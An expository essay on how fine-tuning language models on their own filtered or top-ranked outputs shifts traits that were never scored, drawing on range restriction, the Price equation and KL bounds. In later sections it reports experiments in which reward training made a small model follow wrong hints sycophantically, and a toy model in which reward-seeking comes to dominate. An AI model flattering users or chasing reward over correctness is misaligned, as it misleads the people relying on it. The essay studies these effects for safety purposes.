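# Selection effects when language models are fine-tuned on their own filtered or top-ranked outputs

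## How models are trained on their own selected outputs, and what range restriction is

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it learned in training. Asking it the same question ten times therefore usually produces ten different answers. Developers use this variation by sampling many answers, grading them, discarding the poor ones and training the model further on the rest. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call this procedure "a standard method for training LLM agents". An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task over many steps.

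The grade usually concerns one thing, such as whether the final answer is right. But right answers may also be shorter than wrong ones, sound more confident, or rely on one particular method. A model trained only on outputs that scored well may learn these traits too. A survey of training methods, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), warns that in loops of this kind a weak signal "may simply reinforce superficial patterns". A better score would not entirely remove this risk, since even a perfectly accurate one can be correlated with length or tone.

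Psychologists who study tests face a similar problem. A university that admits only high scorers ends up with students who are unusual in many respects besides their scores, and anyone who studies only those students gets a distorted idea of what the test predicts. This distortion is called range restriction. Judging how far it applies to language models requires some detail about how they are trained.

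### From sampling to training

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write, using a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the example texts become more probable. Developers normally leave the prompt (the user's question or instruction) out of the calculation, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the model learns only from the response. Every part of the response counts toward the adjustment, including an opening pleasantry as well as the decisive line of algebra, and the data doesn't mark which feature got the response selected.

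The score used to select responses can come from a reward model or a checker. A reward model is a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that gives a new answer a higher number the more likely people are to prefer it. A checker is a program that returns a verdict on an answer, for instance by running code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used algebra software to check mathematical answers, built test cases for programming problems, and for some other questions had a language model judge the attempt against a reference answer. The pool is all the outputs sampled before any are discarded, and the selected set is the outputs that are kept.

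The basic procedure is rejection sampling. In Lambert's account, a developer picks a set of prompts, samples several outputs for each from the current model, scores them all, keeps the ones that pass or rank high, and fine-tunes the same model on those. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. The name comes from computational statistics, where it describes sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly by drawing from an easier one and discarding the draws that fail a test. As a pure example, *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) sampled 8 reasoning traces for each of 40,000 chemical reactions, kept only the traces that ended in the correct product, and trained on them.

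The way a developer ranks outputs can affect which questions the model is trained on, as well as which answers. Lambert works through a toy case with five prompts and four outputs each. Keeping the best output for each prompt gives one example per prompt, while keeping the five best outputs overall gives two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth. A pass/fail filter also favors questions that the model already handles well, because more of its answers to them pass. One of the two chemistry models was right on 85.8% of its samples before this stage, and according to the study, plain rejection sampling would mostly have retrained it on reactions it had already solved. Slinko and colleagues point out that many attempts at hard tasks fail, and that the filter discards them even when they are partly correct. When they kept the failed attempts and excluded only the faulty steps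 from the training signal, the model's success rate on a benchmark of software repairs rose by 3.7%, against 2.4% for ordinary filtering.

Best-of-n involves no training. The system samples n outputs for one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how this procedure reweights the model's outputs by rank. The larger the share of the model's outputs that an output beats, the more often it is returned. With n set to 4, an output from the bottom half can be returned only if all four samples come from the bottom half, which happens one time in sixteen. Because only the order of the scores matters, doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale does not change which output is returned.

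The drawback is that n outputs take about n times as much computing as one. Best-of-n distillation moves that extra computing into training. The developer trains the model until a single sample from it resembles the best of n. The simplest way is to sample n outputs per prompt, keep the top one and fine-tune on it, which is rejection sampling with the best-per-prompt rule. Sessa and colleagues also sample from the model while it trains, and reward each output according to how it ranks among outputs of the starting model. This method gives lower-ranked samples less credit instead of discarding them.

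Expert iteration repeats the whole cycle, with each round starting from the model that the last round produced, so the effects of selection can compound. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In each round the model proposes 4 simplifications of each proof in a collection that began with 145,000. The developers use the Lean compiler to find the shortest correct version, and train on it only if it is at most 80% as long as the original. The shortened proofs then become the starting material for the next round. Developers may not retrain the model after every round. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, the first two of three rounds sampled from the same model and only the third from a retrained one. Over the three rounds the developers sampled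 12,225 attempts and accepted 4,960, about 41%.

Reinforcement learning also reweights a model's outputs, moving the model in many small steps toward outputs with higher reward. Sessa and colleagues point out that, under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal end point is the starting model's own distribution with high-reward outputs made more probable and low-reward ones less so. This shift is more gradual than the cut made by rejection sampling, but it is of the same kind, so experiments on reinforcement learning are relevant to the effects of selection.

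### Early systems and present use

Most of these methods were developed between 2021 and 2023. Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, among the early systems that relied on rejection sampling. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model wrote out its reasoning on problems with known answers and was then trained on the reasoning that reached the right answer. In 2023 RAFT ranked outputs with a reward model and fine-tuned on the top ones, while ReST, from Google DeepMind, alternated between sampling a large batch of outputs and fine-tuning on those above a reward threshold. The same year, Meta used rejection sampling in several successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models before adding reinforcement learning.

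The method is still in use, at much larger scale. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the developers sampled several responses per prompt from a model partway through its reinforcement learning, kept only the correct ones, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. They also removed reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a project on models that reason about physical space, the developers drew four attempts per query. They kept attempts that had a correct answer and reasoning that a language model acting as critic found coherent, and they favoured queries on which the surviving attempts agreed. This left about a million examples, which they used to train a fresh copy of the model from an earlier checkpoint than the one that had written them.

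Filters like these explicitly select on style. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on weather reporting, the developers kept at most two fully correct attempts per question. When there were more, they chose those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. If a model becomes terse after such training, it has changed in a way the developers selected for. An incidental trait is one that isn't in the filtering rule but changes because it is correlated with the score. For example, if short attempts also contain fewer expressions of doubt, a preference for short attempts would filter out expressions of doubt as well.

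Outsiders can rarely check how the outputs were selected. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in this kind of training, and finds little published detail on how developers choose prompts or reward models. Someone who has the selected outputs but not the pool they came from is in much the same position as a researcher who has records of a university's students but not of the applicants it rejected.

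### The admissions test

Suppose the university gives every applicant a test and wants to know how well it predicts later grades. The usual measure is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 means the points all lie on a rising line. In psychology, a predictor's validity is its correlation with the outcome it is meant to predict.

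Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the example of a university that admits 200 of 500 applicants, so it has test scores for all 500 but grades for only 200. Among those 200, the test looks less predictive than it is. Their scores all lie in a narrow band near the top, while diligence, health, luck and other factors that affect grades still vary widely, so the test accounts for a smaller share of the differences in grades. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, gives the example of a study of age and athletic performance that recruits only college students. It would reveal very little about the effect of age, even though toddlers and people in their eighties run more slowly than healthy twenty-year-olds.

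Range restriction can lower a correlation substantially. In *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, Dunbar and Linn (1991) simulated 5,000 people for whom a test and a measure of performance had a correlation of 0.60. When they kept only the half with the higher test scores, the correlation fell to 0.398. The slope of the straight line relating the two stayed the same, so each extra point on the test still went with the same average gain in performance.

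The u ratio measures how severe a restriction is. It is the standard deviation of a variable (its typical spread around the average) in the selected set, divided by its standard deviation in the pool. A value of 1 means selection did not change the spread. For a bell-shaped variable, Dunbar and Linn's figures give 0.603 when selection keeps the top half and 0.411 when it keeps the top tenth. Some writers, including Pfaffel and colleagues, use the inverse, so a value above 1 means restriction. Psychometricians, who study how to measure people with tests, have formulas that combine this ratio with the correlation they observe to estimate the correlation among all applicants.

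Range restriction is direct when the university selects on the test itself. Pfaffel and colleagues cite Austrian degree programmes that admit students solely on an entrance examination. Indirect restriction occurs when the university selects on a third variable related to the two under study. For example, it might rank applicants on a combined score from a test and an interview, and later measure how well the test alone predicts grades. Dunbar and Linn call the two kinds explicit and incidental selection, and consider the indirect kind more likely in practice.

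Indirect restriction can also make the weaker of two predictors look like the better one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's calculations, the measure used for selection has a true validity of 0.50 and a second measure has one of 0.45. After selection of the top 30%, these fall to 0.29 and 0.33. Small describes a related mechanism. A student who gets into graduate school despite a low test score probably has some other strength that made up for it, so low scores go together with hidden strengths among those admitted. In Small's simulations, this compensation, combined with admission rules that weighed the criteria badly, could produce negative correlations between an admissions criterion and later performance.

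For language models, the pool of outputs corresponds to the applicants, the selected set to the admitted students, and the score to the admissions test. Suppose a developer keeps the outputs that a reward model ranks highest. If the developer then checks how well the reward model's scores agree with human ratings on those outputs alone, the restriction is direct and the reward model will look worse than it is. If the developer instead measures how length relates to accuracy among the same outputs, the restriction is indirect.

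### An estimation problem and a training target

The two problems in this analogy need different treatment. Psychometricians have an estimation problem. Pfaffel and colleagues want the correlation among all applicants, but they have to infer it from admitted students, who are a biased sample. Every correction in their field is meant to estimate values for the unselected group from data on the selected one.

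The model trainer, by contrast, wants the model to produce outputs like the selected ones. Sessa and colleagues state that best-of-n distillation aims to bring the model's distribution of outputs as close as possible to the best-of-n distribution. For that purpose, the selected set is the target, so it contains no bias to remove.

Suppose 50% of the answers in the pool open with a compliment to the user, but 70% of the selected answers do. An analyst who sees only the selected answers and assumes they represent the original model's behavior will overestimate the rate of compliments by 20 percentage points. With some knowledge of how the answers were selected, the analyst might correct the estimate to 50%. But training on the selected answers would still push the new model toward a 70% rate, and changing that would require different data or a different training method.

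A university cannot observe the grades that rejected applicants would have earned, but a developer who stores the discarded outputs can measure any trait in the whole pool and compare it with the selected set. This comparison shows the target for training, but not how close the trained model gets to it. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model on best-of-8 outputs by ordinary fine-tuning alone, its outputs ranked clearly lower on the reward than those of models trained with their second ingredient. Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs may also change it for reasons unrelated to selection. Lambert's suggested exercises include fine-tuning a second model on outputs drawn at random from the same pool, as a control.

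## How selection raises or lowers traits it does not score

Suppose 10% of the outputs in a pool flatter the user. A checker grades every output only for accuracy, and for whatever reason 60% of the flattering ones pass, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 outputs, 60 of the 100 flattering ones pass, along with 360 of the other 900. Flattering outputs now make up 60 of the 420 selected, or 14.3%, so selection has raised their share by almost half.

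The selection differential of a trait is its mean in the selected set minus its mean in the pool, which here is 4.3 percentage points. A short derivation gives a rule for it that covers any trait and any way of selecting. Give each output a weight, equal to its share of the selected set divided by its share of the pool. An output that passes makes up 1/420 of the selected set and 1/1,000 of the pool, so its weight is about 2.38. A rejected output has a weight of 0. Across the whole pool the weights average exactly 1. The trait's mean in the selected set is then the pool average of weight times trait. Subtracting the trait's mean in the pool leaves the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of a covariance:

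selection differential = Cov(weight, trait)

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of both quantities. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to get higher weights. The rule holds whatever the reason for this tendency. The judge may give flattery higher scores, or the model may happen to flatter when it has high confidence in its answer, and the selected set is the same in both cases.

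For a yes-or-no trait and a pass/fail filter, the covariance is p(1 − p)(a − b)/P, where p is the trait's share of the pool, a and b are the pass rates of outputs with and without it, and P is the overall pass rate. The flattery case gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42, or 0.043. If the pass rates were swapped, flattery would fall to 6.9%. A filter ten times stricter than the original, passing 6% of flattering outputs and 4% of the rest, would produce the same final share as the original, because the pass rates affect that share only through their ratio. The final share also depends on the starting share. With the original pass rates, a trait found in half the pool would rise to 60%, and one that never occurs would stay at zero.

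### The Price equation

Biologists have a more general version of this rule. George Price published it in 1970 as an account of how natural selection shifts a population's average traits between generations. It covers traits that breeders never chose. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tell this story and derive the same equation for a language model in training:

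change in mean trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

In this equation, s is the amount of the trait in an output, Δs is the change in that amount during a training update, and E is an average over the old model's outputs. The weight ω is the probability of an output after the update divided by its probability before. To derive the equation, we write the new mean as an average of new trait values under new probabilities, then replace each new probability with the old one times ω and each new trait value with the old value plus Δs.

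The covariance is the selection term, which measures how far probability has moved toward outputs that have the trait. The other part, the transmission term, measures changes in the outputs themselves. It is zero for a trait that anyone can identify from the text alone, since a flattering sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait defined by the model's internal activity, because training can change how the model represents the same text. The transmission term would also cover edits made after selection, for instance if a developer has the model revise each output before training on it.

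Hard filtering and best-of-n are both choices of weights in this equation. A hard filter gives a weight of 1/P to every output that passes and 0 to the rest. For best-of-n, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning a particular output as Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that a random output scores no higher than that one and F⁻ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When every possible output is rare, the weight is about n × Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the very best outputs become four times as common, an output in the middle of the ranking becomes half as common, and those at the bottom almost disappear.

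These weights describe the data, while the ω in the Price equation for training describes a model before and after an update. The two agree only if training reproduces the selected set perfectly. A model trained on the 420 outputs above could flatter 12% or 20% of the time.

### How far best-of-n moves a correlated trait

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the score and the trait both follow bell curves and are linearly related with correlation ρ. An output that scores one standard deviation above average then has, on average, ρ standard deviations more of the trait than the average output. The top-scoring of n outputs scores, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. The selection differential for best-of-n is ρ times this value, in standard deviations of the trait.

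Suppose answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with the reward. Best-of-4 then lengthens the average answer by about 31 words, best-of-16 by 53 and best-of-64 by 70. Going from 1 sample to 4 adds more words than going from 4 to 16, although the second step takes four times as much additional computing. A negative correlation of the same size would shorten answers by the same amounts.

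Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so its effect on an unscored trait depends on how that trait correlates with the score among those answers. Long answers might score well across a whole dataset only because some topics call for long answers and also happen to be easy. That correlation would not lead best-of-n to favor long answers.

Many traits that matter for safety are yes-or-no properties. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) study methods that train a model to agree with itself, many of which sample k candidate outputs and keep the one with the highest score. They prove a proposition about how this selection affects misaligned outputs, but the argument works for any yes-or-no trait. For a given prompt, let η(s) be the probability that an output with score s has the trait. If η never falls as the score rises, the selected output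 is at least as likely to have the trait as a random one, and this probability never falls as k grows. If η never rises with the score, the selected output is at most as likely to have the trait as a random one, and this probability never rises as k grows. This follows because taking the best of more samples pushes the selected score upward, so if higher scores go with a higher chance of the trait, the average chance also goes up.

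The flattery example fits this proposition, with a score that has only two values, pass and fail. Flattery occurs in 14.3% of passing outputs and 6.9% of failing ones. If the developer samples two outputs and prefers one that passes, choosing at random when both pass or both fail, flattery rises from 10% to 11.8%. With four samples it reaches 13.4%. It cannot exceed 14.3%, the rate among passing outputs, because the score does not distinguish one passing output from another.

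The proposition does not cover a trait that is most common at middling scores, and best-of-n can raise or lower such a trait, depending on n. For example, a trait found in every output between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score, and in no others, starts at 40% of the pool. Best-of-4 raises it to 59%, best-of-16 lowers it to 19%, and best-of-64 nearly eliminates it. A developer who measured the effect at n = 4 and extrapolated to n = 16 would wrongly predict an increase.

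Africa and Mani also suggest using η as a diagnostic. If a trait is equally common at every score, selecting on the score should hardly affect it, so a large change after training must have another cause. Most of the effects in their own experiments were changes with another cause.

### A small total change can still hide a large one

Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to track how far a procedure has moved a model from its starting point. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one; the KL divergence is the average of this value over outputs from the new distribution. It is zero only if the distribution has not changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

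Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula many papers gave for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n returned the better output every time, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible answers that it rarely produces the same one twice. It is too high for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where most samples are alike.

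They also proved a cap on the win rate, the probability that an output of the new procedure scores higher than one from the original model, with ties counting half. The cap is n/(n + 1), because the best of n samples is compared with one more sample from the same source.

| n | Expected top score (SD) | Shift in a trait with correlation 0.3 (SD) | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
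|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 3.17 | 98% |

Beirami and colleagues regard a small divergence as desirable because it implies that the model has largely kept its capabilities. However, a trait can shift markedly even when the divergence is small. The divergence adds up changes over all the ways in which outputs can differ, and the shift in one trait can account for very little of the total. If one keeps sampling for a single prompt until an output passes, the divergence is log(1/P), where P is the pass rate. In the flattery example P is 42%, so the divergence is 0.87 nats. The rise in flattery from 10% to 14.3% alone accounts for about 0.009 nats, roughly a hundredth of that. A tenfold rise in a rare behavior, from one output in a thousand to one in a hundred, would account for only 0.014 nats.

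The divergence between the model's outputs before and after selection limits how far selection can shift a trait. If the trait is normally distributed, shifting its mean by d standard deviations requires a divergence of at least d²/2 nats. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.64 nats, so it can shift the mean by at most 1.13 standard deviations. But it shifts the score itself by 1.03, so this limit rules out almost nothing that selection could do anyway. A simpler limit for rare traits is that best-of-n can make any output at most n times as common, so it can multiply a trait's rate by at most n. A filter that keeps a fraction P of outputs can multiply the rate by at most 1/P.

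Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-n gives essentially the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a particular order-preserving transformation of the reward. In a test on single-turn dialogues about being helpful and harmless, with n = 8, they plotted win rate against average response length for several training methods. They reported that best-of-n reached a high win rate while "minimally affecting off-target attributes", and that a model trained to imitate best-of-n nearly matched it.

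Theory supports best-of-n when it is judged by win rate and total divergence. In small worked examples, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n came very close to the highest win rate possible for a given divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that can only sample and evaluate outputs, best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor but suboptimal for expected reward.

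These results don't address length or any other particular trait. The small change in length in the dialogue test is an empirical finding. The covariance rule suggests that such small changes occur when reward and length are only weakly correlated among answers to the same prompt. Minimizing total divergence also doesn't necessarily minimize the shift in every trait. In the bell-curve case with a correlation of 0.3 between reward and length, the reweighting that achieves a given gain in reward with the least divergence also makes answers longer. If length matters, it may be better to use a different reweighting that achieves the same gain with no change in average length but about 10% more divergence.

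### Filters that change the mix of prompts

The calculations so far apply to a pool of answers to one prompt, or to prompts that behave alike. Real pools mix easy and hard prompts, and applying one pass/fail threshold to the whole pool can change their proportions, as ranking all the outputs together did in Lambert's toy case.

Suppose half the pool answers an easy prompt, where 80% of answers pass, and half answers a hard one, where 20% pass. The easy answers average 100 words and the hard ones 300, so the pool averages 200. Within each prompt, length is unrelated to passing. The filter keeps four easy answers for every hard one, so the selected set averages 140 words. The selection differential for length is −60 words, all from the change in the mix of prompts. Best-of-n would keep one answer for each prompt and leave the average at 200.

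The total covariance is the sum of two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from differences among answers to the same prompt. These parts can have opposite signs. Suppose that passing answers are 20 words longer than the average for their prompt. The selected set then averages 160 words, still below the pool's 200, even though selection favored longer answers to both prompts. A model that learned from these data exactly how to answer each prompt would write longer answers to both, although an analyst who compared only the overall averages would expect shorter ones.

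Filtering by a threshold doesn't have to change the mix of prompts in the training data. Beirami and colleagues analyze a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which samples answers to each prompt until one clears the threshold. Every prompt then contributes one answer, though a hard prompt with a 20% pass rate needs five attempts on average and an easy one with an 80% pass rate needs 1.25. For a given win rate, rewind-and-repeat moves the model further from the original than best-of-n does. It reaches an 80% win rate with a threshold that 40% of outputs clear, at a divergence of 0.92 nats. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with a divergence of at most 0.64 nats.

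Best-of-n can lose its advantage here too if the developer discards prompts on which every sample failed. With four samples per prompt, the developer would discard 41% of prompts like the hard one and almost none like the easy one.

### Trait hitchhiking in trained models

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on models in training. They call it trait hitchhiking when a trait that the reward does not target rises or falls as training makes outputs with that trait more or less probable. All their experiments use a type of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a simplified version of it. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average reward more probable.

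The equation is an identity. For a trait that stays fixed in each output, ω already contains the new model's probabilities, so the covariance must equal the change in the trait's average, even if the model was trained on random text. A close match between the two sides therefore validates the sampling used to estimate them, but it is not evidence that reward caused the change, and it does not predict what training will do. The sampling is worth testing because ω is a ratio of probabilities for whole responses, and a few extreme ratios can dominate an average.

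The evidence on cause comes from a simulation that compared conditions. Researchers replaced the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, making 8,192 pairs. Each pair had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward, and some pairs also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Because rewards were identical in every condition, only the correlation and the trait's starting share could explain the difference.

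Because the table is so small, the researchers could compute both sides of the equation exactly, and the two sides agreed to within rounding error. They then checked how many samples a good estimate requires. With 64 or more per update, the estimated total change was within 0.0052 of the true value. With fewer, the error was as large as 0.0244.

They next trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. In a typical prompt, the model had to calculate (36 + 22) × 6 and was told that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and 8 responses per question. They ran every condition three times with different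 random seeds.

To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended that option and when it recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always follows them scores 1. This design separates the influence of the hint from arithmetic errors or a tendency to choose option B.

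When training hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint. One of the three runs at 50% did the same. The hint's influence stayed near zero at 10%, at 25% and in training without hints. The model trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when tested without hints. Averaged over seeds, the Price equation estimate ended within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

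The pattern across conditions is good evidence that the reward was responsible. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. A hint that is right three quarters of the time beats the model's own answers while its arithmetic is poor, so copying earns more reward and becomes more common. But if the model learns the arithmetic soon enough, copying earns little extra reward, which may be why runs with the same hint accuracy ended so differently. If so, the correlation at the start of training was a poor predictor of how any single run would end.

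Copying a hint that is usually right is itself a way to earn reward, unlike the trait in the simulation, which had no effect on reward and spread only because it tended to occur alongside quality. The hint experiment is therefore closer to a model learning a shortcut than to Belyaev's foxes growing floppy ears.

The last experiment tracked traits inside a model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and rewarded correct answers. They read one layer partway through the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and tracked 15 of the 32,768 features. Before training, five of these correlated with correct answers at about 0.25, five at −0.37 to −0.40, and five hardly at all. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they read, so the features of any given text could not change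 and the transmission term was zero by design.

Over 20 updates, features whose activity initially correlated positively with reward generally became more active, and those with a negative correlation became less active. The five controls stayed close to their starting levels overall. Across three runs, the estimated change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. Both figures would be exactly 1 with unlimited samples, so they indicate that the estimates were good, not that the features matter. The difference between the groups shows that a feature's correlation with reward before training indicated the direction in which it would move. The correlation was less useful for predicting the size of the shift, which varied from feature to feature. Most of the movement occurred within the first three to five updates, while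 the model's accuracy continued to improve, so a rising reward doesn't imply that incidental traits are still shifting.

### From accounting to forecasting

Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as an accounting method. Computing ω requires the updated model, and a developer who has that model can sample from it and count the flattering answers directly. Forecasting would also require a rule for how the covariance changes during training.

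*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, proposes such a rule for one trait, reward-seeking, in a toy model. A language model is reward-seeking when it reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into reward-seeking or not, and tracks how successful each kind is and how quickly it improves with practice. In a single training environment (one type of task with its own reward), reward-seeking can come to dominate because it starts with an advantage or because it improves faster. Adding environments strengthens it if what the language model learns about seeking reward in one carries over to the others better than task-specific skills do. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still come to dominate if the training was varied enough. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that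 getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help when reasoning about reward, and it tests none of them on a trained model.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research on December 3, 2026, moves from toy models to real ones. Apollo's coauthors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The covariance in the Price equation gives only the combined effect of these pressures. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They hope that knowing which pressures make misaligned traits more common will let developers deal with the cause.

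## How selection changes the correlations between traits

Suppose that correctness and polish are unrelated among a model's answers to one prompt. A developer grades each answer on both, adds the two grades and keeps the top half. Among the answers kept, the more polished ones are less correct on average. The developer did not ask for this trade-off, which comes entirely from the choice of which answers to keep. Selection also raises the average of both traits, as the covariance rule predicts. Training a model on these answers therefore targets the trade-off as well as the higher averages.

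Formulas from psychometrics give the size of such changes. They rest on a simpler fact about what selection cannot change.

### What selection leaves intact

A filter that uses only the score treats all answers to the same prompt with the same score alike. It may keep all of them, a tenth of them or none, but it cannot favor the flattering ones among them. So for a given prompt and a given score, every other trait has the same distribution in the selected set as in the pool:

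p(trait | score, prompt) in the selected set = p(trait | score, prompt) in the pool

For a given prompt, selection multiplies each output's probability by a weight that depends only on the output's score. In the conditional probability of an output given its score, this weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and selection leaves that probability unchanged.

Best-of-n meets this condition if it breaks ties at random, because the weights given earlier depend only on the rank of an output's score. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the same weights in a different way, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) derives a similar result for the worst of n.

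The prompt matters because best-of-n compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. An answer that scores 0.7 might be selected on a hard prompt but not on an easy one. Selected answers with that score would then come mostly from hard prompts, and would differ from the pool's other 0.7 answers in any traits that vary with prompt difficulty. With one fixed threshold for the whole pool, the score alone determines whether an answer is selected.

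Pfaffel and colleagues similarly describe range restriction as a missing-data problem. They treat the grades of rejected applicants as "missing at random", which means that once the selection variable is known, whether a grade is missing does not depend on the grade itself. This assumption fails if anything else influenced the decision. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, for example, filtered for readability as well as correctness, so an analyst of their data would have to control for both.

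Selection preserves how common a trait is among passing outputs, but not how often outputs with that trait pass. In the earlier flattery example, 14.3% of passing outputs flatter the user in both the pool and the selected set, but the share of flattering outputs that pass rises from 60% in the pool to 100% in the selected set.

The same is true of regressions, which estimate the average of one quantity for each value of another. Selecting on the score leaves the regression of a trait on the score unchanged over the remaining range of scores, but it changes the regression of the score on the trait. Suppose a reward model's scores and the length of answers both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and each is measured in standard deviations of the full pool. An answer that scores one unit higher is on average 0.5 units longer, both before and after a developer discards the lower half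 of the scores. An answer that is one unit longer scores on average 0.5 units higher in the full pool, but only about 0.22 units higher in the selected set. An analyst who wants to know how much a reward model favors long answers would naturally run the second regression, and on the selected data would find less than half the true effect.

### The two formulas

This invariance gives a formula for correlations under two further assumptions. The first is linearity, meaning that each trait's average changes along a straight line as the score rises. The second is equal variance, meaning that the traits' variances and covariances around those lines are the same at every score. Selection then changes the correlations only by changing the spread of the score.

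For direct restriction, where one of the two variables is the score itself, the formula is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation in the pool, r is the correlation in the selected set, and u is the standard deviation of the score in the selected set divided by its standard deviation in the pool. If ρ is 0.50 and selection keeps the top half of a normally distributed score, u is 0.603 and r is 0.33.

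The formula is fairly accurate on real test scores. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between the two scores was 0.66 in the whole group and 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT. The u ratio for that subgroup was 0.51, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41.

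For indirect restriction, let ρ and r be the correlations between two traits, before and after selection on a third variable, the score. Let a be the first trait's correlation with the score in the pool, and b the second trait's. Let k = 1 − u², which is the fraction of the score's variance that selection removes. Then

r = (ρ − abk) / √((1 − a²k)(1 − b²k))

The product ab is the part of the correlation that arises because both traits vary with the score. Selection removes a fraction k of that part. Each bracket under the root is the fraction of one trait's variance that remains. If one trait is the score itself, a equals 1 and the formula reduces to the direct one.

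When all three correlations are 0.50 and selection discards the lower half, k is 0.637. The numerator is 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.637 = 0.341, and each bracket is 0.841, so the correlation falls to 0.41. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, give the same pair of figures, 0.33 and 0.41. They observe that direct restriction usually distorts estimates of how well a test predicts an outcome more.

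Selection has its largest possible effect when k is 1, because every surviving output would then have the same score. Even then, two traits with a correlation of 0.50 that each have a correlation of only 0.3 with the score would have a correlation of 0.45. Strict selection can therefore do little to change the correlation between traits that are only weakly correlated with the score.

### How selection creates a trade-off

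In the opening example, correctness and polish are uncorrelated before selection, and the score is their equally weighted sum. If the two traits have the same spread, each correlates 0.71 with the sum, so ab is 0.5. When the developer keeps the top half, the numerator becomes −0.32 and each bracket becomes 0.68. The new correlation is −0.47, which Sackett and colleagues also found by simulation.

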